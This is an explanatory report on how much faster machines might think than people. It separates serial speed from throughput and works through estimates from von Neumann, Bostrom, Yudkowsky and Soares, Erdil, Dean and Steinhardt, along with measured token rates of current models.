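# The throughput advantage of machines over human thinkers

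## What it means for a machine to think or work faster

Forecasters of artificial intelligence tend to predict that machines will come to do the mental work people do now, and that they will then do far more of it in a week than people can. This difference in output is the throughput advantage. Forecasters give three reasons for it: machines move from one step to the next faster than people do, they can run for more hours, and they do more calculations per second than a brain.

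In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of one model, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that computing clusters will be large enough for this by about 2027. Later in the essay, he gives two different speed figures in one sentence, writing that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans but ending with ten machine actions for every human one. The larger number may be raw speed and the smaller one the speed after delays in the outside world, but this isn't clear from the sentence.

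Other forecasters give different reasons for expecting machines to think faster than people. In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a model at 30 times human thinking speed, and its human researchers work in shifts around the clock because the AIs "never sleep or rest". *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares how fast transistors switch with how fast neurons fire, and projects minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours. In Edge's *The Singularity*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars of computing to match the brain's 20 million billion calculations per second within about twenty years.

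Each of the three reasons can hold without the others. A program that takes a minute to do what a person does in one second can still run all weekend. A warehouse of computers can do more arithmetic than any brain without producing any single answer sooner.

### Ticks, operations and tokens

A processor's circuits change state in time with a regular signal, and the clock rate is the number of times that signal ticks per second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a rate of around a billion ticks per second for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models. A useful piece of computation may take thousands of ticks.

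A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A chip's FLOP/s can be far higher than its clock rate because thousands of arithmetic units work during the same clock tick. Doubling the number of units doubles the FLOP/s without changing the clock rate.

The brain has no common clock. A neuron, or nerve cell, gathers signals from other cells across junctions called synapses, and sends out a short electrical pulse, or spike, when its voltage passes a threshold. Neurons typically spike 1 to 100 times per second. The brain also does not do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so comparing it with a chip in FLOP/s requires a brain-compute estimate, the number of operations per second that a computer would need to match what a human brain does. Kurzweil's 20 million billion is one such estimate.

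A language model is a neural network, a long calculation done in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and passes the results on. A large model may have about a hundred layers. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Inference Benchmarking*. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and in ordinary generation it produces one new token. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per token.

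The new token then joins the input of the next forward pass, so a language model has to finish one token before it starts the next. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing "340 + 68 = 408". The pass that produces 408 has 340 and 68 among its inputs, so it can't run until the model has written them. But when a model reads a user's question, all the tokens exist from the start, so a chip can process them together.

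Writing one token at a time also makes poor use of a chip, because each step reads all the model's weights from memory to produce a single token. The limit is then usually memory bandwidth, the amount of data per second that the chip can move from its memory to its arithmetic units, and much of its FLOP/s goes unused. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft glossary by an independent researcher, and *Measuring Inference Efficiency* both give this explanation.

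Long reasoning has to go through this token-by-token loop. *AI 2027* explains that information inside a forward pass travels only from earlier layers to later ones. If a chain of reasoning needs more consecutive steps than the model has layers, the model must write an intermediate result as a token and read it back on the next pass. The tokens a model writes for itself while working out an answer are called reasoning tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries only about 16.6 bits, roughly as much as one of the thousands of numbers in the model's internal state. In the scenario, later models feed that internal state directly back in without turning it into words. This would pass more information from one step to the next, but each step would still have to wait for the one before it.

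### Serial speed, latency and throughput

Serial speed is how fast one system completes steps that each depend on the result of the last. For a language model, it is the number of tokens generated per second within a single reply. Latency is the time it takes to complete one step or one answer. For a single step the two are reciprocals, so a latency of 50 milliseconds per token is a serial speed of 20 tokens per second, which Gaikwad converts to about 900 words a minute. Throughput is the total work a system finishes per unit of time across everything it runs in parallel.

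A server that gives 100 users 50 tokens per second each has a throughput of 5,000 tokens per second, but no single line of thought on it runs faster than 50. If one user asks a hard question that takes 10,000 reasoning tokens, which is at the upper end of what NVIDIA expects from reasoning models, that user waits 200 seconds. The server produces a million tokens in that time, 99% of them for other users.

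The other 99% of the server's capacity could help this user only if the question could be split into parts that do not depend on one another's results. With the whole server, a search through 100 unrelated documents, at 100 tokens each, could finish in two seconds. A proof in which every line depends on the one before would still take the full 200 seconds.

The 100 requests that share a forward pass are called a batch. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI chips, operators like large batches because one reading of the weights serves every request, which raises total output, though each user may get tokens more slowly. "Tokens per second" can therefore mean either the system's total output or the rate each user receives. NVIDIA labels these "tokens per second per system" and "tokens per second per user", but headline figures often omit the label.

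A user's full wait is the time to the first token plus the time to generate the rest. If the first token takes one second and a reply of 1,000 tokens then arrives at 50 per second, the wait is about 21 seconds and the user's average rate is 48 tokens per second. The measured speed also depends on what is timed. Gaikwad distinguishes the bare model, the service around it (with its queues and safety filters) and the compound system, in which the model also searches, runs programs and waits for the results. For someone who has handed over a task, only the compound system's wall-clock time matters, which is the time that passes for an onlooker from the start of the task to its end.

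The word "faster" can easily shift in meaning between the speed of a single line of thought and throughput. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* denies that models of its day thought faster than people in any meaningful sense, but that denial concerns a single line of thought. It would still call the cognition of AIs faster "in some important sense" if all of them together did far more arithmetic per second than all human brains, which is a comparison of throughput.

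### Counting in human hours

Comparing a machine's speed in tokens with a person's requires a human pace, an assumed rate of human thought in words. There is no agreed figure. Epoch AI uses 380 words per minute, and a chart in *AI 2027* uses 10 words per second, or 600 per minute. The server generates each reply at 50 tokens per second, or 37.5 words per second, which is about 5.9 times human pace by Epoch AI's figure and 3.75 times by the figure in *AI 2027*.

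Speed is then one factor of four in an accounting identity:

*human-equivalent hours per week = copies × speed relative to a person × hours running × share of the output that is usable*

One copy that runs at 5 times human pace for all 168 hours of the week, with all its output usable, does 1 × 5 × 168 × 1 = 840 human-equivalent hours of work. That is 21 times a 40-hour working week, with a factor of 5 from the faster pace multiplied by a factor of 4.2 from running without a break. If only half the output is usable, the total drops to 420 hours, or 10.5 times the working week.

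Multiplying the number of copies by their speed and running time measures throughput, not latency. One copy working at five times human speed for a full week does 840 human-hours of work, and so do five copies working at human speed. The two arrangements are equally good for five unrelated jobs, but a single chain of dependent steps takes five times as long on the slower copies. The factors also affect one another, since copies and speed use the same chips, and an early mistake can affect more of the later work in a longer unattended run.

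The usable share accounts for wrong answers, work that someone has to redo, and wordiness, since a token of machine text may not be worth a token of human thought. At 380 words per minute, a person gets through about 30,000 tokens' worth of thought in an hour. For software tasks that take a person an hour, drawn from a study by the research organisation METR, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens. Generating those tokens alone, at 50 per second, takes between 33 minutes and five and a half hours. A model that is nearly six times as fast as a person in words is therefore a little under twice as fast at the job at the low end of that range, and more than five times slower at the high end. In the identity, speed stays at 5.9 and the usable share falls to 0.3 or 0.03. Epoch AI adds that GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than a person's thinking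 time would suggest, so the "share" there would be above one.

How much output is usable also depends on how long the task would take a skilled person. The usual measure is a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

By the identity, *AI 2027*'s 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed supply about a billion human-equivalent hours a week, as much as 25 million people working full time. But the scenario equates those copies with only 50,000 of the best human coders at the same 30-fold speed, a usable share of one quarter. A footnote gives roughly eight copies per coder, which does not obviously agree with the four implied by the headline numbers. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* offers perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents", and soon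 afterwards a speed of ten times human or more. If the 100 million already includes some of the speed, multiplying the two numbers would count that part twice.

The next two sections cover speed relative to a person. "From switching speed to speed of thought" follows the path from transistor to token, and "How fast current models run, and what speed costs" covers measured rates and the number of copies, which operators trade against speed. "What working around the clock adds" covers the hours, and "How much of the speed reaches the finished work" covers the usable share. Calculations per second are not in the identity, but some estimates of the number of copies use them, dividing a stock of computing power by a brain-compute estimate. This method gives OpenAI about 100,000 digital workers, while Epoch AI's token count gives 7 million. "How the brain's operations per second are estimated"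 and "Why operations per second do not measure intelligence" discuss the method and its limits, and "What the speed comparisons support" combines the factors.

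## From switching speed to speed of thought

The hardware argument for fast machine minds starts from the fact that electronic parts switch much faster than neurons fire. The argument is older than the transistor computer. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch estimated that nerve cells were about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes, which early computers used as switches. He wrote that nerve cells sometimes reach 200 pulses per second but average closer to 20.

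### Von Neumann's comparison

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the comparison at length in *The Computer and the Brain*. He wrote it for a lecture series at Yale in the spring of 1956 but was too ill to give the lectures. The unfinished manuscript came out in May 1958, after his death, according to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*.

Von Neumann chose to measure a neuron's speed by the time it needs before it can respond normally again, which he put at about 15 milliseconds. A pulse arriving at a synapse sets off a pulse in the next neuron much sooner, within a few ten-thousandths of a second. He included recovery time for electronic parts as well. The vacuum tubes and transistors of his day took between a ten-millionth and a millionth of a second, which made them 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons.

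Von Neumann did not conclude that computers would think that much faster. Neurons were far smaller than tubes and transistors and used far less energy, by a factor of 100 million to a billion. A brain could therefore do about 10,000 times as many switching operations per second as a machine of the same volume or power consumption. He expected brains to work on many things at once and computers to work mostly in sequence. He added that the two arrangements are not freely interchangeable, because some operations need the results of others. In this report's terms, he estimated that the brain had higher throughput for its size and the computer had higher serial speed.

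He also noticed that a single pulse conveys little. The nervous system mostly signals a quantity by how often a nerve fires, usually between 50 and 200 times per second. A machine that codes numbers this way needs about a hundred pulses to convey a number to within one per cent. At 200 pulses per second, that takes half a second.

### A hundred steps in half a second

Half a second is also roughly how long a person needs to recognise an object. If each neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to do its part, only about 100 neurons can act one after another in that time. McClelland (1989) credits the computer scientist Jerome Feldman with making this estimate in 1981, and notes that step-by-step programs for perception generally needed hundreds of thousands of steps.

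The brain must therefore do a great deal in parallel. In 1982 Feldman and Ballard proposed massively parallel models of the mind to replace the usual models, which were based on serial computers. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called the small number of sequential steps the most obvious constraint biology puts on theories of thought. This constraint became known as the 100-step rule.

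An article in the magazine Nautilus gives the example of a player about to hit a ball. By the time signals have crossed two or three synapses in the player's retina, parallel circuits have computed the ball's position, direction and speed. A neuron has about 1,000 inputs on average, so it can combine a thousand signals in one step. A computer that adds numbers in pairs needs at least ten rounds to add up a thousand of them, however many adding circuits it has.

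With so few steps available, the brain can't spend half a second reading each signal to within one per cent. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* infers from the same timing that one neuron passes at most a few bits to another, and that most of the information must be in the pattern of connections. Consistent with this, Treves et al. (1997) report that face-sensitive neurons in macaques convey much of the information about which face the animal sees within a few tens of milliseconds, enough time for only a handful of pulses.

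The figure of 100 steps is rough. Von Neumann's 15 milliseconds would allow only 33 steps in half a second, and one millisecond per step would allow 500. Fifteen milliseconds is probably too long a time per step, since a signal that passes to another neuron doesn't have to wait for the previous one to recover.

The 100-step rule considerably reduces the speed advantage suggested by the hardware ratio. A program that needs hundreds of thousands of steps for a task the brain does in 100 takes thousands of times as many steps, which would cancel most of the advantage von Neumann found. To keep the full advantage, a machine would have to do the task in about as few steps as the brain, which requires a comparable amount of parallel hardware.

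But the rule only covers quick reactions. Someone who works on a proof for an hour has time for about 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each. When those steps depend on one another, adding parallel circuits can't make up for slow ones, and faster parts could speed up this kind of thinking the most.

### Speed superintelligence

The usual name for a much faster mind, "speed superintelligence", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group, summarises his definition as a system that can do what a human mind does, only faster. Bostrom contrasts it with a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't.

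Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain that is detailed enough to think as the original does. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which is about right, since eight million hours is a little over 900 years. To the slower of these two minds, a dropped teacup seems to fall for several hours. (A one-metre drop takes about 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter would be closer.)

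In this passage, Bostrom assumes a working emulation and considers what extra speed would do for it. He gives his reasons for expecting such speeds elsewhere in the book, in an excerpt that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second, ten million times as fast. Von Neumann's ratio had grown at least a hundredfold because transistors had improved and neurons had not. Bostrom also accepts the 100-step rule, and thinks the actual number of steps in under a second may be only a few dozen.

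Signals also travel faster in machines. Nerve signals move along axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, at up to 120 metres per second. Light in an optical link moves at up to 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times faster. Bostrom uses this difference to compare how large a brain and a machine can be if any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres per second, the parts can be at most 60 centimetres apart, which limits the brain to about a tenth of a cubic metre. An electronic machine with the same time limit could be the size of a dwarf planet.

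But ten milliseconds is a long time for a machine meant to think thousands of times faster than a person. If signals had to travel between any two of its parts and back within one tick of a clock running at 2 billion ticks per second, the machine could be at most 7.5 centimetres across, even if the signals moved at the speed of light.

### The 10,000-fold calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and its supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains the numbers. They take a billion transistor switchings per second and 100 spikes per second for the fastest neurons. They then allow for 1,000 switchings, one after another, to do the work of each spike:

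*1,000,000,000 switchings per second ÷ 1,000 per spike = 1,000,000 spikes' worth of work per second*

*1,000,000 ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000 times human speed*

Without the allowance of 1,000, the ratio would be ten million, the same as Bostrom's. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a simple machine that would run at that speed. Its transistors record which neurons are firing, and fixed wiring determines which ones fire next. They doubt that this machine could do what a brain does, because real spikes are not just on or off, and because a brain with fixed wiring can't learn. So they suppose that hundreds of transistors record the strength of each spike, and that this strength changes 1,000 times along the spike's route, with each change depending on the one before.

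Speed depends on how many transistors have to switch one after another, not on the total number. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has thousands of logic gates, but many of them work in parallel, so the answer is ready within a few ticks. A neuron may well do far more than 1,000 operations' worth of computing, but that would mean the machine has to be larger. It would have to be slower only if the extra operations couldn't run in parallel.

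The allowance of 1,000 is still a guess. It covers the information that a spike passes on, but not the process that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no consensus on how many transistors that process would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 switchings in series. At 10,000 switchings, the machine would think 1,000 times faster than a person, and at ten million it would think at human speed. The spike rate makes less difference. With 1,000 switchings, Bostrom's rate of 200 spikes per second would halve the speed advantage to 5,000, and McCulloch's average of 20 would raise it to 50,000.

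Yudkowsky and Soares offer the calculation as a bound on what physics allows. They say it doesn't predict how many transistor operations a full simulation of a neuron would need, and it doesn't describe any existing AI system. This is easy to miss because they write that AIs could think 10,000 times faster "on current hardware". That could be true of current transistors if somebody knew how to wire them into the right circuit. The chips that run language models contain such transistors but use them very differently.

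### From ticks to tokens

Ege Erdil made this objection in early 2024, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He was answering an older form of the argument, which he says Yudkowsky used in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Erdil calculates how long a language model takes to produce one token, starting from the chip's speed.

His example is NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processor that ticks 1.41 billion times per second. A matrix multiplication, the operation that applies a layer's weights, takes the chip many ticks. Access to its nearest memory takes about 30 ticks and to the next level 200 to 350, and setting up each operation takes more time, so even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 ticks. One large enough to keep most of the chip's arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks.

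With about 100 layers and at least two matrix multiplications in series in each, a forward pass needs about 200 of them, one after another:

*200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second*

The clock rate doesn't appear in this calculation. One commenter replied that the clock still matters, because slowing it a thousandfold slows a fixed circuit by exactly the same factor. This is true of a single circuit, but it doesn't help much in comparing a chip with a brain, where the amount of useful work per tick is unknown.

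Erdil's 50 tokens per second follows from the operator's wish to use the chip efficiently and is not a physical limit either. With the shortest possible multiplications, a forward pass would take 200 × 4.5 microseconds, or 0.9 milliseconds. That would give about 1,100 tokens per second but leave most of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

A large model couldn't reach that speed on one A100, because the chip also has to read the weights from its main memory, at about two terabytes per second. A model with 175 billion two-byte weights takes up 350 gigabytes, so reading them all in 0.9 milliseconds would take nearly 200 chips, which would then lose time passing results to one another. Commercial services have nevertheless exceeded 50 tokens per second since Erdil wrote, and "How fast current models run, and what speed costs" gives the measured speeds.

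His figures can be compared with the 10,000-fold calculation by using the rate at which a person thinks in words. At 50 tokens per second, the A100 goes through 28 million clock ticks per token. A person thinking at Epoch AI's 380 words per minute takes about 118 milliseconds to think the equivalent of one token, during which a fast neuron could spike about 12 times. The chip therefore takes about 2.4 million ticks to do what the person does in one spike interval, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares allow 1,000.

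| Assumption | Ticks in series per spike interval | Speed relative to a person |
|---|---|---|
| One switching does the work of one spike | 1 | 10,000,000 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares' allowance | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| A100, shortest possible multiplications | about 107,000 | about 130 |
| A100, efficient use | about 2,400,000 | about 6 |

The first two rows use a clock of a billion ticks per second, and the last two use the A100's 1.41 billion. The upper rows also describe a machine that does what a brain does, while the lower rows only count words, regardless of their quality. Even so, the table shows why most of the factor of 10,000 is lost. The A100's transistors are fast enough for it, but the chip uses thousands of times more ticks per unit of output than Yudkowsky and Soares allow.

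### Dedicated circuits and long wires

Much of that waste comes from using the same circuits over and over. NVIDIA's H100, the successor to the A100, has the equivalent of about 560,000 units that can each multiply and add once per tick, so a model with 175 billion weights has to use each unit about 310,000 times per forward pass. A commenter on Erdil's post, who works on chips for running AI models, proposed giving every weight its own unit and estimated that a whole layer would then take about ten ticks.

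At the H100's clock rate, such a machine would process about 175 million layers per second. The commenter assumed the brain performs about 1,000 steps per second, which would make the machine 175,000 times faster per step. His own figure was a million because he assumed a faster clock. The machine would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s, about 2,400 times what one copy of GPT-4 was rumoured to use. He didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower machines that share their hardware are worth more for the same silicon and power. A single line of thought would also leave nearly all of the machine idle, since only one layer at a time could work on it.

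Erdil answered that a machine of this kind would be too large to run so fast. He considered one with a million billion units, closer to the scale of a brain, and calculated that its silicon would cover about two square kilometres. Light can cross one kilometre about 300,000 times per second. If every part had to share one clock, the clock could tick no faster than that, only 300 times the commenter's figure for the brain.

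The commenter replied that no engineer would run the whole machine on a single clock. Thousands of chips would each have their own clock, with the units for any one layer close together and optical links between the groups. Erdil thought the delay per token would be much the same, and his objection is reasonable for a single line of thought. Separate clocks let the machine start on other requests while a signal travels, which helps throughput, but the next layer still can't begin until the signal arrives.

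How much distance slows a machine depends on the size of the network. The silicon for the 175-billion-weight model would cover roughly 300 square metres, or 3 square metres for each of 100 layers. A signal that crossed each of these patches once would travel less than 200 metres per forward pass, which takes light about 0.6 microseconds. Distance alone would still allow a million or more passes per second, more than 100,000 times human pace. This estimate leaves out cooling, switching delays and everything else that slows real machines, but it suggests that distance is a serious obstacle only for much larger networks.

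Another commenter estimated that a desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts of heat per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. Since engineers usually use extra power to raise clock speed, he took this 100,000-fold difference to mean that silicon could run the brain's computation much faster. But the speedup also depends on how much computation silicon does per joule compared with the brain. By Erdil's figures, an H100 draws 700 watts to match the estimated calculations of a 20-watt brain. If he is right, the advantage shrinks from 100,000-fold to about 3,000-fold, and that is a gain in operations per second, which need not all be serial speed.

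### Possible minds and existing ones

Some of Erdil's critics replied that if a clock tick is too short to be a step of thought, then so is a spike, because the intervals between a neuron's spikes don't match any useful piece of mental work either. This seems right, but it means that neither number in the ratio measures thinking. A comparison also has to include how many ticks and how many spikes a given thought takes.

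The ratio is still informative about machines that someone might build one day, because it implies that the speed of transistors would not keep a machine at human pace. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares' allowance were too small by a factor of 1,000, the machine would still think ten times faster than a person. The 100-step rule counts against serial programs, but it supports their case. If the brain can recognise an object in about 100 steps, then some network can do it in that few, and electronic parts could in principle go through the same steps much faster. The ratio can't show that anyone will find the right network, or pay for hardware that runs it at such speeds.

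The ratio is nearly useless for existing systems, because their speed depends on how many clock ticks they use per token and how useful each token is. The people in the discussion disagreed less about this than one would expect from the headline numbers. Erdil accepted that AIs can think faster than humans, but not by seven orders of magnitude. One of his critics agreed that dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate is the wrong calculation. This critic expected AIs to eventually think and act 10 to 100 times faster than people, perhaps only after decades, and based this on future algorithms.

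A machine can also reach human level while it is still slower than a human. Erdil's example is chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but needed a supercomputer. He says that programs on ordinary computers could match the best humans only with far more time to think. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough, because human players were much better at choosing which moves to examine. Yet the processors in those ordinary computers already ticked about a million times as often as a neuron fires.

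## How fast current models run, and what speed costs

A chip's memory bandwidth sets a minimum time for every forward pass. Besides the model's weights, the chip has to read the stored context, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. (Engineers call this store the KV cache.) The pass can't finish before the chip has read all this data:

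*time per token ≥ (bytes of weights + bytes of stored context) ÷ memory bandwidth*

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, lists the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's H100 as about 3.6 terabytes per second. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. Ordinary generation reads all the weights for each token, which takes 19 milliseconds, so a single H100 can't give any user more than about 51 tokens per second. Extra arithmetic units wouldn't raise that limit. Storing each weight in half a byte would double it, though such coarse rounding can make a model worse.

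### Copies against speed

Dean applies this limit to an AI company in 2027 that has designed its own chips. Each chip is as large as 60 H100s, holds 17.8 terabytes and reads 720 terabytes per second. The model has 10 trillion weights of half a byte each, or 5 terabytes. Requests average 20,000 tokens of context, which take up another 25 gigabytes per request. A chip that served one request at a time could generate about 143 tokens per second.

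But the requests in a batch share one reading of the weights, and each adds only its own stored context. After setting aside 1.8 terabytes for other uses, Dean finds room on the chip for 440 requests:

*5 TB of weights + 440 × 25 GB of context = 16 TB per pass*

*720 TB per second ÷ 16 TB = 45 tokens per second for each request*

Each user now gets tokens at about a third of the speed, but the chip produces 19,800 tokens per second in total, 138 times as many as before. Because the chip costs the same to run for an hour either way, each token costs less than a hundredth as much.

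A thousand of these chips can run 440,000 copies of the model at 45 tokens per second each. Dean's faster setup spreads each model over ten chips, which read their shares of the weights at the same time, and batches only ten requests. Each pass then reads about 5.3 terabytes at 7,200 terabytes per second, which allows about 1,350 tokens per second per copy. The thousand chips now run only 1,000 copies, each 30 times as fast, and total output drops from 19.8 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, about a fifteenth.

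Dean makes two changes at once here, and their costs are very different under his formula. The middle rows of this table apply the formula to each change separately.

| Chips per model | Requests per batch | Tokens per second, each copy | Copies on 1,000 chips | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 45 | 440,000 | 19.8 million |
| 1 | 10 | 137 | 10,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 440 | 450 | 44,000 | 19.8 million |
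| 10 | 10 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1.35 million |

Splitting the model over ten chips makes each copy ten times faster without reducing total output. Cutting the batch from 440 requests to ten makes each copy only another three times faster, and it causes the entire fifteenfold loss of output because fewer requests share each reading of the weights.

The free factor of ten is unrealistic because the formula leaves out communication delays. Chips that share a layer have to exchange partial results before they can start the next one. Dean assumes links fast enough to make this delay negligible, and acknowledges that his curves don't fully account for communication between chips. His model has 250 layers, so at 1,350 tokens per second it has about 3 microseconds for each layer. Erdil gave 4.5 microseconds for the smallest matrix multiplication on an A100, so Dean's chip would have to be much quicker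 at small steps.

Batch size is also limited, because each added request requires more arithmetic. At two operations per weight, a batch of 440 requests, each generating 45 tokens per second, needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, four times what Dean's chip can do with 16-bit numbers. Chips usually work faster on shorter numbers, so this chip might just reach that rate with four-bit ones.

Dean's forecast for early 2027 lies between the two extremes. He expects 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second each on about 4,000 chips, or 69 million tokens per second in total. With each copy running at 45 tokens per second, the same chips could produce 79 million, so a fivefold gain in speed reduces total output by only an eighth. If the links between chips are good enough, only extreme speedups reduce total output by much.

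Dean's table shows that he expects 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second at the end of 2027, partly because he thinks a model with a fifth as many weights will be more capable by then. His summary instead gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed, or 667 tokens per second each. That is about 2.6 times the total output in the table, and Dean doesn't explain the difference.

### Steinhardt's rule and his forecast for 2030

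In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposed, as a general rule, that a model can run k² times faster if its operator accepts k times less throughput.

The rule makes sense given how chips divide up a large matrix multiplication. Each chip works on a block with three dimensions, two from the weight matrix and one from the batch. A block that is k times smaller in every dimension requires k³ times less arithmetic but only k² times less data. When reading the data limits the speed, the chip finishes the smaller block k² times sooner but does k³ times less arithmetic, so its output per second falls by a factor of k.

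Steinhardt used GPT-3 as an example, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights whose main multiplication uses a matrix of 12,288 by 49,152 numbers. An A100 chip can work on blocks as small as 1,024 by 1,024 before reading from memory slows it down, so up to 576 chips could share the multiplication, 72 times as many as in a standard eight-chip server. Steinhardt expected a speedup of only about 30 times, because coordinating so many chips takes time.

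For the 30-fold speedup in Dean's example, k is about 5.5, so the rule predicts a 5.5-fold loss of throughput, while Dean's numbers give a 15-fold loss. For the fivefold speedup in Dean's early-2027 forecast, the rule predicts that throughput falls by more than half, while in Dean's numbers it barely falls. Both are calculations about idealised chips, and their only common result is that, for the first few multiples of speed, throughput falls by a smaller factor than speed rises.

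Steinhardt used the rule in a forecast of what large language models would be like in 2030. His median guess was that they would run at 5 times human pace, and he put the middle half of his probability between 0.5 and 20 times. To estimate the number of copies, he assumed that whoever trains a model still has the chips afterwards, and calculated how much text the same amount of computation could generate. For GPT-3 the sum is:

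*3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for training ÷ 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ tokens*

Steinhardt equated human thought with 500 tokens per minute, which makes this about 3,400 years of continuous thinking. He then assumed that training computation would grow 33,000-fold by 2030. Under the usual scaling rule, developers would use this growth to increase both model size and training text about 180-fold. The larger model would need about 180 times more computation per token, so the computation used to train it could generate about 180 times as many tokens as before. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for the computation used to train it, and correcting for this gives 2.5 million years. Steinhardt lowered his central estimate to 1.8 million human-years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million, mainly because developers could run short of training text.

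At 5 times human pace, 1.8 million copies would each do a year's work in 2.4 months. Steinhardt added that the operator could instead run 360,000 copies at 125 times human pace, each doing a year's work in three days. But this contradicts his own rule, under which running each copy 25 times faster cuts total throughput to a fifth. The chips could then run only 1/125 as many copies, or 14,400. These would do 14,400 years of work in three days and take the full 2.4 months to do 360,000. The faster setting is useful when a result has to arrive within days, but it gets less done overall.

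### Guessing ahead and faster memory

A model can also produce more than one token each time it reads its weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, just as it can process a user's whole question at once. Suppose the small model proposes four tokens, and the first two match what the large model would have produced but the third doesn't. The pass then yields three tokens, the two that matched and the large model's own third.

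If each guess takes 1 millisecond and the large model's pass takes 20, three tokens arrive in 24 milliseconds instead of the 60 that ordinary generation needs. The text is as good as the large model would have produced alone, provided guesses are accepted and rejected in the usual way. The time saved depends on how predictable the text is. Speculative decoding also relies on arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, so it helps less when a large batch already uses them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, supplies an optional speculative decoding module with its V4 Pro model.

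Faster memory raises the limit directly. A GPU keeps the weights in memory chips next to the processor. Cerebras makes a processor out of a whole silicon wafer and stores the weights on the wafer itself, so it can read 21,000 terabytes per second, about 5,800 times as much as an H100. Dean puts the price of this wafer at $2–3 million and that of an H100 at $40,000, which makes bandwidth far cheaper on the wafer but each gigabyte of storage 100 to 150 times as expensive. The wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, enough for a model with about 40 billion weights. A larger model needs several wafers, and the stored context of many users takes up a lot of this expensive memory.

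The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, cites a test in which Cerebras hardware ran Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, at 1,500 tokens per second. Even at two bytes per weight, the wafers could read the whole model from memory in under 7 microseconds, which would allow about 100 times that speed. The remaining delays on hardware like this come from the sequence of steps inside each layer and from moving data between wafers.

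### Speeds and prices in 2026

The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis has listed it at about 80. Artificial Analysis gives 71 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, but an earlier summary from the firm put Astra at 54, and one of the firm's comparison tables has it at 45.

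Gaps of this size are normal for a service whose speed depends on how many people are using it. Some of the difference may also come from the firm's definitions, since one of its charts divides the tokens by the time for the whole request, including the wait for the first token. The leading models probably run at between 45 and 80 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* puts that model at 62, within this range. Anthropic's product pages list how much faster the fast setting is for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but not a rate in tokens per second.

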